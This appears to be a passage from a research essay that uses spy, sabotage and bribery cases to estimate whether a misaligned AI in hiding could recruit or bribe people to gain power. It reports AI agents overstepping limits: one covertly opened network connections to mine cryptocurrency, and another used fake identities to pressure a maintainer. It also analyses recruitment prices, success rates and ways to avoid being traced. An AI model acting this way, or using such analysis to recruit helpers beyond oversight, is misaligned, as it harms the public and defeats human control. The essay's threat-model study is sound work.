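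Nobody can put a price on the list of sources, because the KGB paid Ames $50,000 for information he thought worthless, got the list without agreeing a price, and then paid him much more to keep him. His total comes to around $280,000 a year, about four times his CIA salary of just under $70,000 and near the top of the range for the Peruvian congressmen.

Ames's case counts against the sceptics' argument that a bribe gives the buyer only a weak hold on the person bribed. His crime bound him to the KGB, which had no need to threaten him. The KGB also held him with money he had not yet received. By May 1989 it had paid him $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 in Moscow. Hanssen, according to CBS News, was promised $800,000 beyond what he was paid. Such a promise is cheap for the buyer, who keeps the money if the spy is caught. The KGB's record of regular payments made its promises credible,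 and a new, unknown buyer would have no such record.

The KGB nearly exposed Ames by how it used the information he sold. It arrested so many people so quickly that the CIA's Soviet operations virtually collapsed, and his handlers told him they regretted the danger this put him in. At least ten sources lost their lives, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Ames still lasted nine years, during which he bought a $540,000 house with cash. A spy's risk of exposure depends on whether anyone reports him and whether anyone acts on the report. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, took his suspicions to a supervisor after hearing that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed them.

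### A seller who chose his buyer

Hanssen never told the KGB who he was, so it could not have picked him out for recruitment. He first offered his services in 1979 to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which paid him at least $21,000. In 1985 he went to the KGB instead, partly because he thought it paid better. It paid him at least $500,000 over the next six years. He resumed spying in 1999 and received another $50,000. In February 2001 the FBI found a package containing a further $50,000 meant for him, and arrested him six days later.

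Dawn calls his motives financial and quotes him as saying, "I wanted to get a little money and get out of it". The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, whose staff interviewed him extensively, found a mixture of low self-esteem, a wish to show how clever he was, a lifelong fascination with spying, the money, and a belief that he would get away with it. The Inspector General's account is probably closer to the truth, though money mattered more by 1999, when his debts were at their worst and he hoped to raise about $100,000.

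Money was a weaker reason for Hanssen to keep spying than it was for Ames. He stopped in 1981 after his wife caught him reading a message from the GRU, and he said he then gave several thousand dollars to charity. He stopped again in December 1991, just after collecting $12,000. He said he stopped that time out of guilt, but the Inspector General's staff were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for spies. If they are right, he stopped because the risk had risen.

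Buyers may also refuse a real offer of valuable secrets because they suspect a trap. In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage and tried to give him a package. The officer would not take it, and the Russians made a formal protest, apparently believing that the US government had sent Hanssen to provoke them.

### 209 Americans who spied

Famous spies are a small and unusual sample. Herbig's study for the US Defense Department covers 209 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. She and her colleagues drew the cases mainly from newspapers, biographies and other published works, and looked for missing facts in several agencies' classified files. The 209 include people convicted in court, and others who defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors but against whom the evidence was clear. Coders judged each person's motives from these records.

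| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Money the only motive | 29% | 35% | 10% |
| Money the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |

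Herbig had payment information for 172 people. Of these, 94 received nothing, including 46 who were caught before they could pass anything on and another 24 who spied out of loyalty or ideology and did not ask for money. Excluding the 46 who were caught, about 62 percent of the people received something. Most of the sums were modest. Of the 78 people who received money, 60 got less than $100,000, including 28 who got less than $10,000.

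Money has become less important since 1990, but it was still at least part of the motive for 37 of the 67 people in the latest period, or 55 percent, down from 78 percent in the 1980s. The 28 percent figure in Herbig's summary is lower because it is a share of all recorded motives, and many people had several. Some of the fall is because the study includes more leakers and other offenders since 1990 who were not selling secrets to a foreign government in the traditional way.

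Blackmail or another form of coercion was the only or main motive for just five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. This is some evidence that an AI could not easily replace payments with threats, although people who gave in to threats may have been good at keeping quiet.

Herbig could tell how 207 people were recruited. Of these, 120 volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 30, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 57, or 28 percent. Volunteers are probably over-represented, because many of them went to embassies that the FBI was watching, while recruits with professional handlers may have been harder to catch. The figures also leave out everyone who turned a recruiter down.

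### Cases since 2024

Recent prosecutions include people who sold secrets for little money and people who did not want money at all. Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, received about $42,000 between 2022 and 2024 for at least 92 sensitive documents, according to the Justice Department. That is about $460 a document. The buyer, who lived in China and posed as a client from a consulting firm, had found him on a freelance work website shortly after he received his top-secret clearance. A court sentenced Schultz to 84 months in prison. He had received $500 for each month of that sentence, so he either charged little for the risk or badly underestimated it.

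Nathan Laatsch worked in the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that looks for disloyal insiders. He offered secrets to a foreign government in return for possible citizenship, and prosecutors say he explained that he did not share the Trump administration's values (SC Media, *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt*). But he gave them to an undercover FBI agent, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026 (JNS, *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*). Joseph Schmidt, a former army sergeant, offered information to Chinese intelligence while trying to move to China after a mental health crisis. He was sentenced to four years in prison (Justice Department, *Former JBLM Sergeant sentenced to four years in prison*, 2025).

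Courts also punish failed attempts heavily. According to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison*, Jareh Dalke, a former employee of the National Security Agency, received 262 months for trying to send secrets to Russia. That is more than three times Schultz's sentence. An insider who weighed such sentences carefully would presumably want far more than $42,000.

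### Any insider, or one in particular

Some people have accepted little money for valuable secrets. Schultz sold 92 documents for the price of a car. Brian Orr, a computer engineer in Herbig's study, took $5,000 from an undercover FBI agent for data that could have helped someone seriously disrupt the US military's satellite network. These prices may not be typical, but if they are, somebody who needs a particular insider can expect to pay tens of thousands of dollars, which is hardly an obstacle.

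But these are the prices of people who were willing to sell. Suppose 3,000 employees have the access a buyer wants, and one in a thousand would sell for $50,000 (invented figures again). The chance that at least one of them would sell is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent,

while the chance that a particular employee would is 0.1 percent. The KGB was usually in the first position. It wanted American secrets and could take them from any CIA officer, FBI agent or radioman who turned up. It even got some of them twice. Ames betrayed Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were working for the FBI, in June 1985, and Hanssen betrayed the same two men in October.

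On this view, $50,000 was the price of recruiting Ames when he was in debt, and is a poor guide to what another CIA officer would have wanted. Walker and Pelton also approached the Soviets themselves, and both needed money. The CIA fired Edward Lee Howard in 1983, and he retaliated by revealing several of its operations to the KGB. The KGB had not caused the debts or the grievance. Someone who needs a particular insider may find that the insider has neither. If the insider realises that nobody else will do, he can also hold out for more money, as the owners of Peru's television channels could.

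This evidence does not show that the KGB could not have bought a chosen person at these prices. There is no list of the people it approached and failed to buy, and Herbig's table of payments does not separate volunteers from recruits, which would be the most helpful comparison. Schultz did not volunteer; a stranger found him and hired him cheaply. But the buyer still needed someone who could get more highly classified material. He and Schultz discussed recruiting such a person, and Schultz tried to recruit a friend who worked at the US military command responsible for China.

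The best example of deliberate recruitment in Herbig's study is Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who worked for a Chinese intelligence contact. He befriended James Fondren, a retired air force officer, at a country club in the late 1990s. Fondren wrote about 30 papers for $800 to $1,500 each, a total of $24,000 to $45,000 over eleven years. He became more useful in 2001, when he returned to a government job with a top-secret clearance. In 2006 Kuo met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst with access to plans for arms sales to Taiwan. Kuo gave him cash, paid for meals, trips and gambling in Las Vegas, and suggested he might become a partner in a consulting firm. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan.

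The sums were again small. Kuo mainly supplied friendship, time and the plausible prospect of a future job, which those sums don't include. He also didn't need Bergersen in particular, since other officials must have had similar access.

Recruiting in this way also linked the recipients to each other. The FBI found Kuo's name in an address book while investigating a different Chinese spy, and followed him to Bergersen. It arrested Kuo in 2008 at Fondren's house, and so found Fondren too. Kuo then helped to convict Fondren, and a court cut Kuo's sentence from 188 months to five years. The sceptics suspected that people would have a lot to gain by informing on a secret payer, but in this case the payer gained by informing on somebody he had paid.

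A misaligned AI that could use any of thousands of insiders might recruit successfully at the prices in these cases, so long as it survived being reported by some of the people it approached. If it needed one particular official or engineer, the prices would be a poor guide. It would also find it harder than the KGB to attract volunteers. Of the volunteers in Herbig's study whose first step is on record, more than half went to a foreign embassy, where they could expect to find a government that wanted secrets and might pay for them. An AI in hiding would have no embassy for volunteers to visit, and if it advertised that it was buying, some of the replies would probably come from the FBI.

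## Strangers hired online by states and by AI agents

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled Russian diplomats, which left Moscow with fewer intelligence officers there. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Russia adapted by hiring ordinary people through messaging apps such as Telegram, usually paying them in cryptocurrency. Iran does much the same in Israel. These recruits know little about who is paying them beyond a username, so their cases are a better guide than the Ames case to what an AI in hiding could buy.

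### A warehouse fire in London

The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) describes one such job. In June 2023 Earl, a drug dealer from Leicester, joined a Telegram channel linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that came under the direct control of the Russian leadership that month. Two anonymous accounts offered him money for "missions". The first, on 20 March 2024, was an arson attack on a warehouse in East London from which two firms sent goods, including satellite equipment, to Ukraine. The damage came to about £1.3 million. According to BBC News' *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*, Earl was supposed to get £9,000, less than a hundredth of the value of the damage.

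Earl did not go to the warehouse himself. He offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver. All five men sentenced for the fire knew they were helping to burn down a warehouse, but only Earl knew at the time that it was for Russia's benefit.

They did it badly. Security cameras filmed Mensah and another man, who dropped a knife. The Russian side criticised the work and apparently refused to pay the full fee, and BBC News reports that Earl had gone ahead early without approval. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah soon after. The arrests ended a plan to attack a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a critic of Vladimir Putin. Earl had already agreed to pay Ashton Evans, a contact in South Wales, £25,000 for the wine shop attack.

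Evans knew about the warehouse attack in advance and did not report it. Reeves boasted to a friend about the later plans. Evans had been buying cocaine from Earl, and people with crimes of their own to hide may be much less likely to go to the police. A secret may therefore be less likely to leak as more people learn it than sceptics expect.

### What the jobs pay

Most of the sums are small. The table combines the London figures with prices from RUSI, Ynet's *How Iran built a spy ring in Israel*, and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), which updates a dataset on Russian sabotage that the centre keeps with the think tank GLOBSEC.

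| Job | Price | Result, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | from a few dollars | |
| Filming vandalism against a British mosque | £100 | advertised on Telegram |
| Installing a camera | $400 | |
| Scouting in Poland | about $600 | a Canadian teenager received it in Bitcoin |
| Looking for a buried bag in an Israeli park | nearly $1,000 | the recruit went and found no bag |
| Burning a British police car | £2,500 | advertised on Telegram |
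| Burning the East London warehouse | £9,000 to Earl | carried out; Earl received less |
| Burning an IKEA store in Vilnius | €10,000 | carried out; the arsonist got a used car instead |
| Murder | up to $10,000 | |
| Destroying the Mayfair wine shop | £25,000 to Evans | prevented by police |

The price depends on the recruit as well as the job. At a Warsaw workshop that RUSI helped run, one participant said that Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get. Some recruits risk long prison sentences for this money. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian agent behind arson attacks in Odesa region in October 2024 sentenced* describes an unemployed man who looked for easy money on Telegram, set fire to a car and a village community club, and received ten years in prison. Another unemployed Ukrainian got 15 years for burning railway signalling equipment, according to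 UA.News' *Russian agent sentenced to 15 years for setting fire to Ukrzaliznytsia equipment* (2026).

Workshop participants also said that recruits often don't receive the promised sum. Unlike Ames, a new recruit on Telegram has no record of past payments to go by. Russia still finds recruits, so an unknown payer doesn't seem to need a reputation to get someone to do a single small job. Schuurman (2026), in *Russia's low-level agents*, studied 145 recruits and found that more than a third took part in several operations. Presumably most of those had received something the first time.

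### How often the jobs succeed

ICCT counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and nearly all took part at least partly for money. Roughly a quarter had criminal records, and eleven were under 18.

An earlier version of the dataset contained 110 incidents up to July 2025. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that the perpetrators carried out 89 of them and the authorities foiled 21. That is a success rate of 81 percent, but the researchers warn that intelligence services don't always disclose the plots they stop. Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than succeeded, which would put the rate below 50 percent.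 The services have an interest in looking effective, but they also know of plots that the researchers don't, so the true rate is probably well below 81 percent. Neither figure includes offers that nobody accepted.

This disagreement hardly matters for the cost of a single fire. If Russia paid €5,000 for every attempt, successful or not, each success would cost about €6,200 at a success rate of 81 percent and €10,000 at 50 percent. The rate matters far more for a plan in which every step must work. If a plan needs ten jobs to succeed, and their outcomes are independent, its chance of success is about 12 percent at the higher rate and 0.1 percent at the lower one.

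Russia's campaign does not need every step to succeed. RUSI points out that even failed attacks spread fear and use up police time. But a seizure of power requires particular things to happen at particular times.

Known cases may also make these recruits look less capable than they are. Riehle (2026) objects to the popular term "disposable agents" and argues that the focus on such people leaves out recruits who haven't been caught and are moving on to harder tasks. The public record lags behind events. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in February 2026, 29 dated from early 2025 or before.

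### Iran's recruits in Israel

The Jerusalem Post reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, said it had thwarted 120 Iranian spying incidents in 2025 and that prosecutors had indicted 25 people that year for spying for Iran. The Shin Bet also said that plots using Israelis rose 400 percent over 2024. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, reports that Israel had arrested at least 70 suspects by June 2026. These figures cover only the people and plots that Israel caught, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

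One of the accused was a 14-year-old who, prosecutors say, answered a Telegram message about work and received more than $1,170 in cryptocurrency for tasks such as spraying slogans and filming streets near a Tel Aviv hospital. When his handlers also asked for pro-Iranian graffiti on the foreign minister's home, he replied that he was at school but could do it in the holidays.

The nearly $1,000 paid for looking for a bag in a park was clearly more than the errand was worth. It may have been a test of whether the recruit would follow instructions, and he later put up posters and sprayed graffiti. The Shin Bet and ICCT both describe recruits who start with small errands and go on to more serious crimes. Some Israeli recruits would not or could not go that far. Ynet's *Spies among us* reports that one handler discussed assassinating the prime minister, the defence minister or the head of the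 Shin Bet with a recruit named Maman, who answered that their security made it impractical. All Israel News' *Over the past two years, Tehran tried to build a spy ring* reports Israeli authorities' view that the Iranians were too impatient, whereas Israel spent years training its own agents in Iran. If that is right, a more patient payer might get more out of the same people.

JNS's *Israeli couple hired by Iran to assassinate prominent figure* says that a significant number of Israelis who received suspicious approaches did not respond and alerted the authorities. Iran kept recruiting anyway. In the earlier calculations, one report to the authorities ended the buyer's chances, but a handler in Tehran loses at most a recruit and an account. Whether an AI could also keep recruiting after being reported depends on whether investigators could trace it. Payments do leave traces. RUSI recounts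 that blockchain analysts traced payments of about $1,000 each to three saboteurs in Europe back to a single broker's wallet.

### What the recruits knew

These cases partly support the premise that an AI could hire people who would refuse if they knew what the work was for. ICCT found that many of the youngest recruits did not know who they were working for. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers used a white supremacist Telegram group to offer a bounty for the same house, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there.

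Other recruits knew or guessed who was paying them. Prosecutors say the 14-year-old suspected that it was Iranians and did the work anyway. ICCT classes 26 people as believers in the Russian cause, and all but one of them knew whom they served. It counts Earl's group among the 26, which fits Earl but not the men who set the fire, because the judge accepted that they learned its purpose only afterwards. A payer can evidently hide who benefits from a crime, but it is much harder to hide from an arsonist that he is committing one.

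### AI agents as employers

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have done much less hiring than Russia or Iran. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes jobs on RentAHuman, a website where agents advertise for people. They include taking a photograph, tasting a food product and judging the quality of a high school in Haiti. In February 2026 an agent advertised for somebody to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi, presumably at David's request and perhaps for publicity. Krook calls the site a prototype and notes that some users consider it a scam. The advertisements don't prove that anybody did the work or got paid, and none of the jobs he lists is a crime.

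Agents have handled larger sums than these jobs would cost, though not always well. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions one that sent tokens worth $450,000 when it meant to tip somebody $100, and another that an attacker tricked into handing over $100,000. A third, which researchers at Alibaba were developing, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. That comes closer to a misaligned AI raising its own money, but the agent did not hire anyone. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent with fake identities had pressed the maintainer of an open-source software project, who refused.

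The rest is argument about what could happen. Marino and Juels suggest that agents might use cryptocurrency to hire helpers, and that smart contracts could help attract them. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met, so the recipient of a bribe would not have to trust the payer. But the program needs reliable evidence that the job is done. The delivery of a file would be fairly easy to verify, but a fire in a warehouse would be harder.

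Krook mainly asks who would be liable. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to found the company and run the meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the AI is not a legal person. That leaves the hired people, who are liable only if they knew about the crime. Otherwise, English law calls them innocent agents, and perhaps nobody is liable. If a user instead gets round an agent's safeguards to rob a bank, the user is guilty.

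The rule about innocent agents protects people who think they are doing something lawful, so it would not have helped the men who burned the London warehouse. The judge ruled that the fire's terrorist connection could count against all of them at sentencing, even those who did not know of it. She compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case without caring what is inside and turns out to have taken someone's medicine.

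So innocent agents can be used only for jobs that look lawful on their own, such as renting storage space. People would do these for ordinary wages, with nothing extra for the risk of prison. In a German case that comes fairly close to this, prosecutors said that three Ukrainians had posted two parcels containing GPS trackers so that Russian intelligence could learn a delivery company's routes and later send firebombs along them. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart sentenced one of them to 15 months and acquitted the other two (Simsek, 2026, *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot*). Krook wants hired people to be liable for commonly known risks even without proof of intent, which might lead them to ask more questions or demand higher pay.

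### What this labour can and cannot do

Strangers hired online can reach almost anything the public can, including warehouses, parked cars, railway signals and the street outside a minister's house. They can photograph, deface or burn it, usually for less than $15,000. An AI with a modest amount of cryptocurrency could probably hire them too, and it might supervise many more at once than a human handler could.

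Some of the most serious attacks required more than recruiting strangers through an advertisement. One of the three men who blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 reportedly had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed bombing. A network with couriers in several countries sent the parcels that exploded at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham in 2024.

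Access is the other limit. None of the 70 or more Israelis had access to classified information, according to New Lines Magazine, so they could not have sold Iran the kind of secrets Ames sold to the KGB. No one in these cases could have delivered a vote in parliament, a court ruling or a regiment either. The few people who can have more to lose than an unemployed man on Telegram, so his price is very weak evidence of theirs.

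## Foreign payments to legislators

A member of parliament can question a minister, introduce a bill or vote, which a stranger on Telegram cannot. But he has only one vote, and parliaments decide most things by majority. What he can deliver for a bribe therefore depends largely on what the rules let him do alone, and the man in the cheapest recent case could do little except talk.

### A price list for speeches

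Nathan Gill represented Wales in the European Parliament, first for the UK Independence Party and later for the Brexit Party. In September 2025 he admitted eight counts of bribery dating from December 2018 to July 2019. The money came from Viktor Medvedchuk, a Ukrainian politician and close friend of Vladimir Putin, through Oleg Voloshyn, a former Ukrainian MP. The Central Criminal Court's *R v Nathan Gill* (2025) describes payments for particular services.

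| When | What Gill did or agreed to do | Money mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Read out a speech that Voloshyn had written | a payment, size not stated |
| February 2019 | Gave a television interview and got four other members to give interviews | €5,000 |
| March 2019 | Spoke in a debate and got five members to comment on Ukraine | €5,000 and $2,000 |
| May 2019 | Criticised Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on television | €2,000 |
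| May and June 2019 | Agreed to help host Medvedchuk at the Parliament and invite colleagues | €4,000, besides $13,000 that Voloshyn said he owed |
| July 2019 | Submitted a written question and agreed to arrange friendly comments | "compensation", size not stated |

Gill reliably did what he was paid to do. He read the first speech word for word, and the Parliament published his question on its website. Shipton, in *Nathan Gill 'part of bigger pro-Russian network than has yet been exposed'*, quotes a description of that two-minute speech, which began at 8.21 in the evening. The speech opened with support for Ukraine's sovereignty, then turned to the treatment of two television channels. Medvedchuk's associate owned one of the channels, which later broadcast an interview under a headline about what "MEPs" condemned, although Gill was the only one interviewed. None of the eight counts against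 Gill concerns a vote, and Medvedchuk seems to have been buying material for a Ukrainian audience.

The other members were apparently not paid. The judge said there was no evidence that any of them knew Gill was being paid, and Gill told Voloshyn that a German member would not need "rewarding". A politician can't charge much for saying something that others will say for free, so Gill's price is a poor guide to what it costs to change a politician's mind.

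The judge found the total hard to work out because Voloshyn paid in cash instalments. In September 2026 another judge put Gill's benefit at £22,592.41 (about $30,000) and gave him six months to repay it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Disgraced former Reform Wales leader ordered to pay back £22,500*. Shipton gives a figure of £40,000. Gill is serving ten and a half years, so on the court's figure he received about £180 for each month of his sentence, less than the army analyst Schultz did.

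Police stopped him at Manchester Airport in September 2021 on his way to Russia, more than two years after the last of these offences. Nearly all the evidence came from his phone. The government then ordered a review of foreign money in British politics. RUSI's *The Nathan Gill Case* recounts that the review reported in March 2026 and recommended tighter safeguards on political finance.

### Cash in Brussels

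The sums in the Qatargate affair are much larger, but courts have established much less about them. In December 2022 Belgian police found €1.5 million in cash at the homes of Eva Kaili, a Greek vice-president of the European Parliament, and Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former Italian member, according to Європейська правда's *Суд Бельгії відхилив заяву про припинення розслідування топкорупції в Європарламенті* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Qatar and Morocco gave politicians money and gifts in return for political favours.

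No trial had begun more than three years later. Panzeri made a deal with prosecutors in 2023 for a reduced sentence, but the other suspects deny the charges (Reporter.gr's *Qatargate*). In February 2026 a Brussels appeal court rejected their claims that investigators had violated parliamentary immunity and gathered evidence illegally, which allowed the investigation to continue. In June Belgium issued an arrest warrant for Dimitris Avramopoulos, a former EU commissioner (Euronews' *Belgium issues arrest warrant for ex-commissioner Avramopoulos* (2026)). Neither the ruling nor the warrant is a finding of guilt.

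The prosecution has had setbacks. The first investigating judge withdrew because his son had close contacts with the son of one of the accused, according to Vesti.bg's *Разследването "Катаргейт" в ЕП продължава*. In December 2025 the European Parliament refused to lift one member's immunity, saying Belgium had not supplied enough evidence. Kaili was still attacking the case in October 2026 (Newpost's *Εύα Καϊλή* (2026)). Newsbeast's *Εύα Καϊλή για Qatargate* quotes her as saying that a court in Milan had examined the same evidence and shelved the case. She is a defendant, and a decision in Milan would not bind the Belgian courts.

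The €1.5 million is the cash that police found on particular days. Nobody has shown in court who paid how much of it for which act, so it can't be treated as the price of any of them. Qatar also appears to have gained little from the alleged payments. In November 2022 Kaili praised Qatar's record on labour rights in a speech to the Parliament, but the same week the Parliament passed a resolution criticising Qatar's treatment of migrant workers. The arrests then led the Parliament to suspend work on visa-free travel for Qataris, which Qatar had wanted.

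### Donors in Australia

Much of the money in Australia's donor affairs was lawful. Chau Chak Wing, a property developer and Australian citizen, gave the main parties more than A$4 million over about a decade, which the parties declared. Nobody has charged him with a crime over these donations. In 2021 a court awarded him A$590,000 in damages for a television report that linked his donations to Chinese influence.

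Huang Xiangmo, a Chinese property developer with permanent residence in Australia, and his companies and associates made more than A$2 million in political donations. His company also paid a A$5,000 legal bill for Sam Dastyari, a Labor senator. The payment was lawful, and Dastyari declared it. In June 2016, standing beside Huang, Dastyari told Chinese-language reporters that the South China Sea was China's own affair, which contradicted Labor's policy. Australian journalists later reported that Huang had just threatened to withhold a promised A$400,000 from Labor because its defence spokesman had criticised China.

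If the threat was meant to change Labor's policy, it failed. Dastyari resigned as a party spokesman that September. He announced in December 2017 that he would leave the Senate, after reports that he had warned Huang that the authorities might be tapping his phone. Prosecutors never charged him with taking a bribe. The A$5,000 may have had little to do with what he said, since a senator who raises money for his party also has reason to please a donor who gives it hundreds of thousands.

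New South Wales bans donations from property developers, and in 2022 the state's anti-corruption commission concluded that Huang was the true source of A$100,000 in cash that Labor's Sydney office had received in 2015. Other people had signed for the money as *straw donors*, people who give someone else's money in their own names. By 2022 Huang had left Australia, and the government had cancelled his residence permit.

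In 2018 Australia made covert interference on behalf of a foreign government a crime, created a public register of people who lobby for foreign governments, and banned political donations from foreigners. The donation ban would not have stopped Chau, who was a citizen, or Huang while he was a permanent resident. The first person convicted under the interference law, Di Sanh Duong, had arranged a donation of A$37,450 to a Melbourne hospital. Prosecutors said he hoped to use it to win influence with a federal minister, and he did gain a public appearance with the minister. A court sentenced him to two years and nine months in prison.

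### What one chairman could do

Robert Menendez had far more influence to sell than Gill or Dastyari. He was the senior Democrat on the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee and at times its chairman. By custom, an administration waits for the committee's leaders to approve a large arms sale before going ahead, so Menendez could hold up a sale without winning a vote.

In 2022 FBI agents searched Senator Menendez's New Jersey home and found gold bars worth nearly $150,000 and more than $480,000 in cash, some of it stuffed into boots, according to TRT World's *US court finds Senator Menendez guilty on all charges in corruption case*. He said he had earned the cash legally and that the gold was his wife's. In July 2024 a jury convicted him on every count, including taking bribes from three New Jersey businessmen and acting as an agent of Egypt.

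The payers were businessmen with interests in Egypt, Qatar and New Jersey, rather than the foreign governments. One of them, Wael Hana, had ties to the Egyptian government and a company that certified halal meat. The New Republic's *There’ll Be No Escape for Bob Menendez This Time* summarizes the indictment's account of what Menendez did for him. When Egypt gave Hana's company a monopoly on certifying American meat exports, Menendez pressed an official at the US Department of Agriculture to stop objecting. The official refused, but the company kept its monopoly. Menendez also secretly wrote a letter for Egypt to send to him and other senators, asking them to help release military aid that was on hold.

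Arms were worth more to Egypt than any letter. Prosecutors said Menendez worked to speed up a $99 million ammunition sale to Egypt. When a newspaper reported two further sales worth about $2.5 billion, his wife sent Hana the article and wrote, "Bob had to sign off on this." Signing off on those sales was probably the most valuable act in any of these cases, but it is unclear how much the bribes changed, because the United States had been arming Egypt for decades and might have sent many of these weapons anyway.

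Menendez's acts for Qatar were closer to Gill's. Another of the businessmen, the developer Fred Daibes, was seeking investment from a company run by a member of Qatar's royal family. Prosecutors said Menendez made public statements praising Qatar and passed them to Daibes to show to the Qataris. The investment company later invested tens of millions of dollars.

Menendez is serving 11 years, Hana eight and Daibes seven. Nadine Menendez, whom a separate jury convicted in 2025, is serving more than four years. An appeal court heard their requests for new trials on 24 September 2026. Their lawyers rely partly on a clause of the Constitution that protects members of Congress from prosecution for their legislative work (Warren, 2026, *Ex-NJ Sen. Bob Menendez trying to get his 'gold bars' corruption conviction*).

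### The sheikh who did not exist

All these cases involve people who took money or are accused of taking it, so we can't use them to estimate how often legislators refuse. Abscam, an FBI operation from 1978 to 1980, is more useful for that because the FBI made the offers itself and filmed the responses.

The FBI set up a fictitious company, Abdul Enterprises, with the help of Melvin Weinberg, a convicted swindler. Agents claimed to represent rich Arab sheikhs looking for investments. In July 1979, on a yacht in Florida, an agent told Angelo Errichetti, the mayor of Camden, New Jersey, that the sheikhs might one day need to settle in the United States. Errichetti and a Philadelphia lawyer named Howard Criden then set out to find officials who would help for money. According to *United States v. Myers* (E.D.N.Y. 1981), the agents paid six members of the House of Representatives.

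The first was Michael Myers of Philadelphia. Minutes before meeting him in an airport hotel, the agents told Errichetti that the payment would be $50,000 (about $230,000 today) instead of the promised $100,000. Myers still came in and took it. He promised to introduce a private bill, one that benefits named people, to keep the sheikhs in the country. The middlemen took most of the cash, and Myers kept $15,000. He later complained to two other agents that he had expected to keep $50,000, and they offered him $35,000 more.

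Raymond Lederer, also of Philadelphia, wanted even less. Criden's law partner Louis Johanson knew him, and another partner testified that Lederer said he would "gladly do it for Lou" in return for $5,000 towards his next campaign (Newman (1982), in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Michael O. Myers*). The agents handed him $50,000 in a paper bag, and the middlemen kept $45,000 of it. House members then earned $57,500 a year, so Lederer's share was about one month's salary and Myers's about three, close to the range for the Peruvian politicians. Myers and Lederer promised their help for a single payment, however, rather than the monthly payments the Peruvians received.

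We don't know whether they would have delivered, since there was no sheikh to admit to the country. Myers told the jury that he had been "playacting" and never meant to do anything for the money. The jury did not believe him, but a real buyer would have had to worry that he was pretending, with no jury to decide the question. Jurors apparently doubted that another congressman, John Murphy, had fully committed himself. They acquitted him of bribery but convicted him of lesser offences, including taking an unlawful gratuity.

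Two members turned the agents down. Senator Larry Pressler of South Dakota told them that their proposal might be illegal, then walked out (Time's *The FBI Stings Congress*). Representative John Murtha refused the $50,000 but said he was not interested "at this point", according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. He later testified against two colleagues. Richard Kelly, a Florida congressman, refused the money at first but later accepted it. The trial judge threw out the case against him because the agents had kept pressing after he refused (Bryant, 1982, *United States v. Kelly*). An appeal court restored the case the next year.

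Nine members of Congress discussed the sheikhs' business with the agents. Six took cash, and a seventh, Senator Harrison Williams, agreed to help in return for a promised investment in a project he had a stake in. Courts convicted all seven. They made up 78 percent of the nine, a rate that would be alarming if the nine were typical of Congress.

The legislators approached were not typical, because middlemen had chosen most of them. Criden and Errichetti earned nothing from a congressman who refused, so they had every reason to bring only those they thought would accept. Johanson brought two men he already knew. The EBSCO account says Errichetti named 31 politicians for possible meetings. Dividing the seven by 31 to get a rate of 23 percent would also be wrong, because some of the seven came through other middlemen and some of the 31 never received an offer. Pressler heard from a Washington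 socialite who seems to have thought the sheikh wanted to give to campaigns. He was apparently the only member nobody had judged corruptible beforehand, and he was the only one who refused outright. One case proves little, but it suggests that the middlemen's choices explain much of the 78 percent.

Time reports that several other politicians, including three New Jersey congressmen, came forward to say they had resisted an approach. Most had dealt with Joseph Silvestri, a pushy real estate dealer. Their claims are hard to check, and politicians had an incentive to make them that week. A Senate Select Committee later recommended that agents offer a bribe to a named person only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect him. This rule would be fairer to the targets, but it would make any future acceptance rate even less representative.

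Abscam shows that convictions are a poor measure of how many legislators would take a bribe. According to the Reagan Library, courts had convicted only ten members of Congress of taking bribes up to 1970, and Abscam alone added almost as many.

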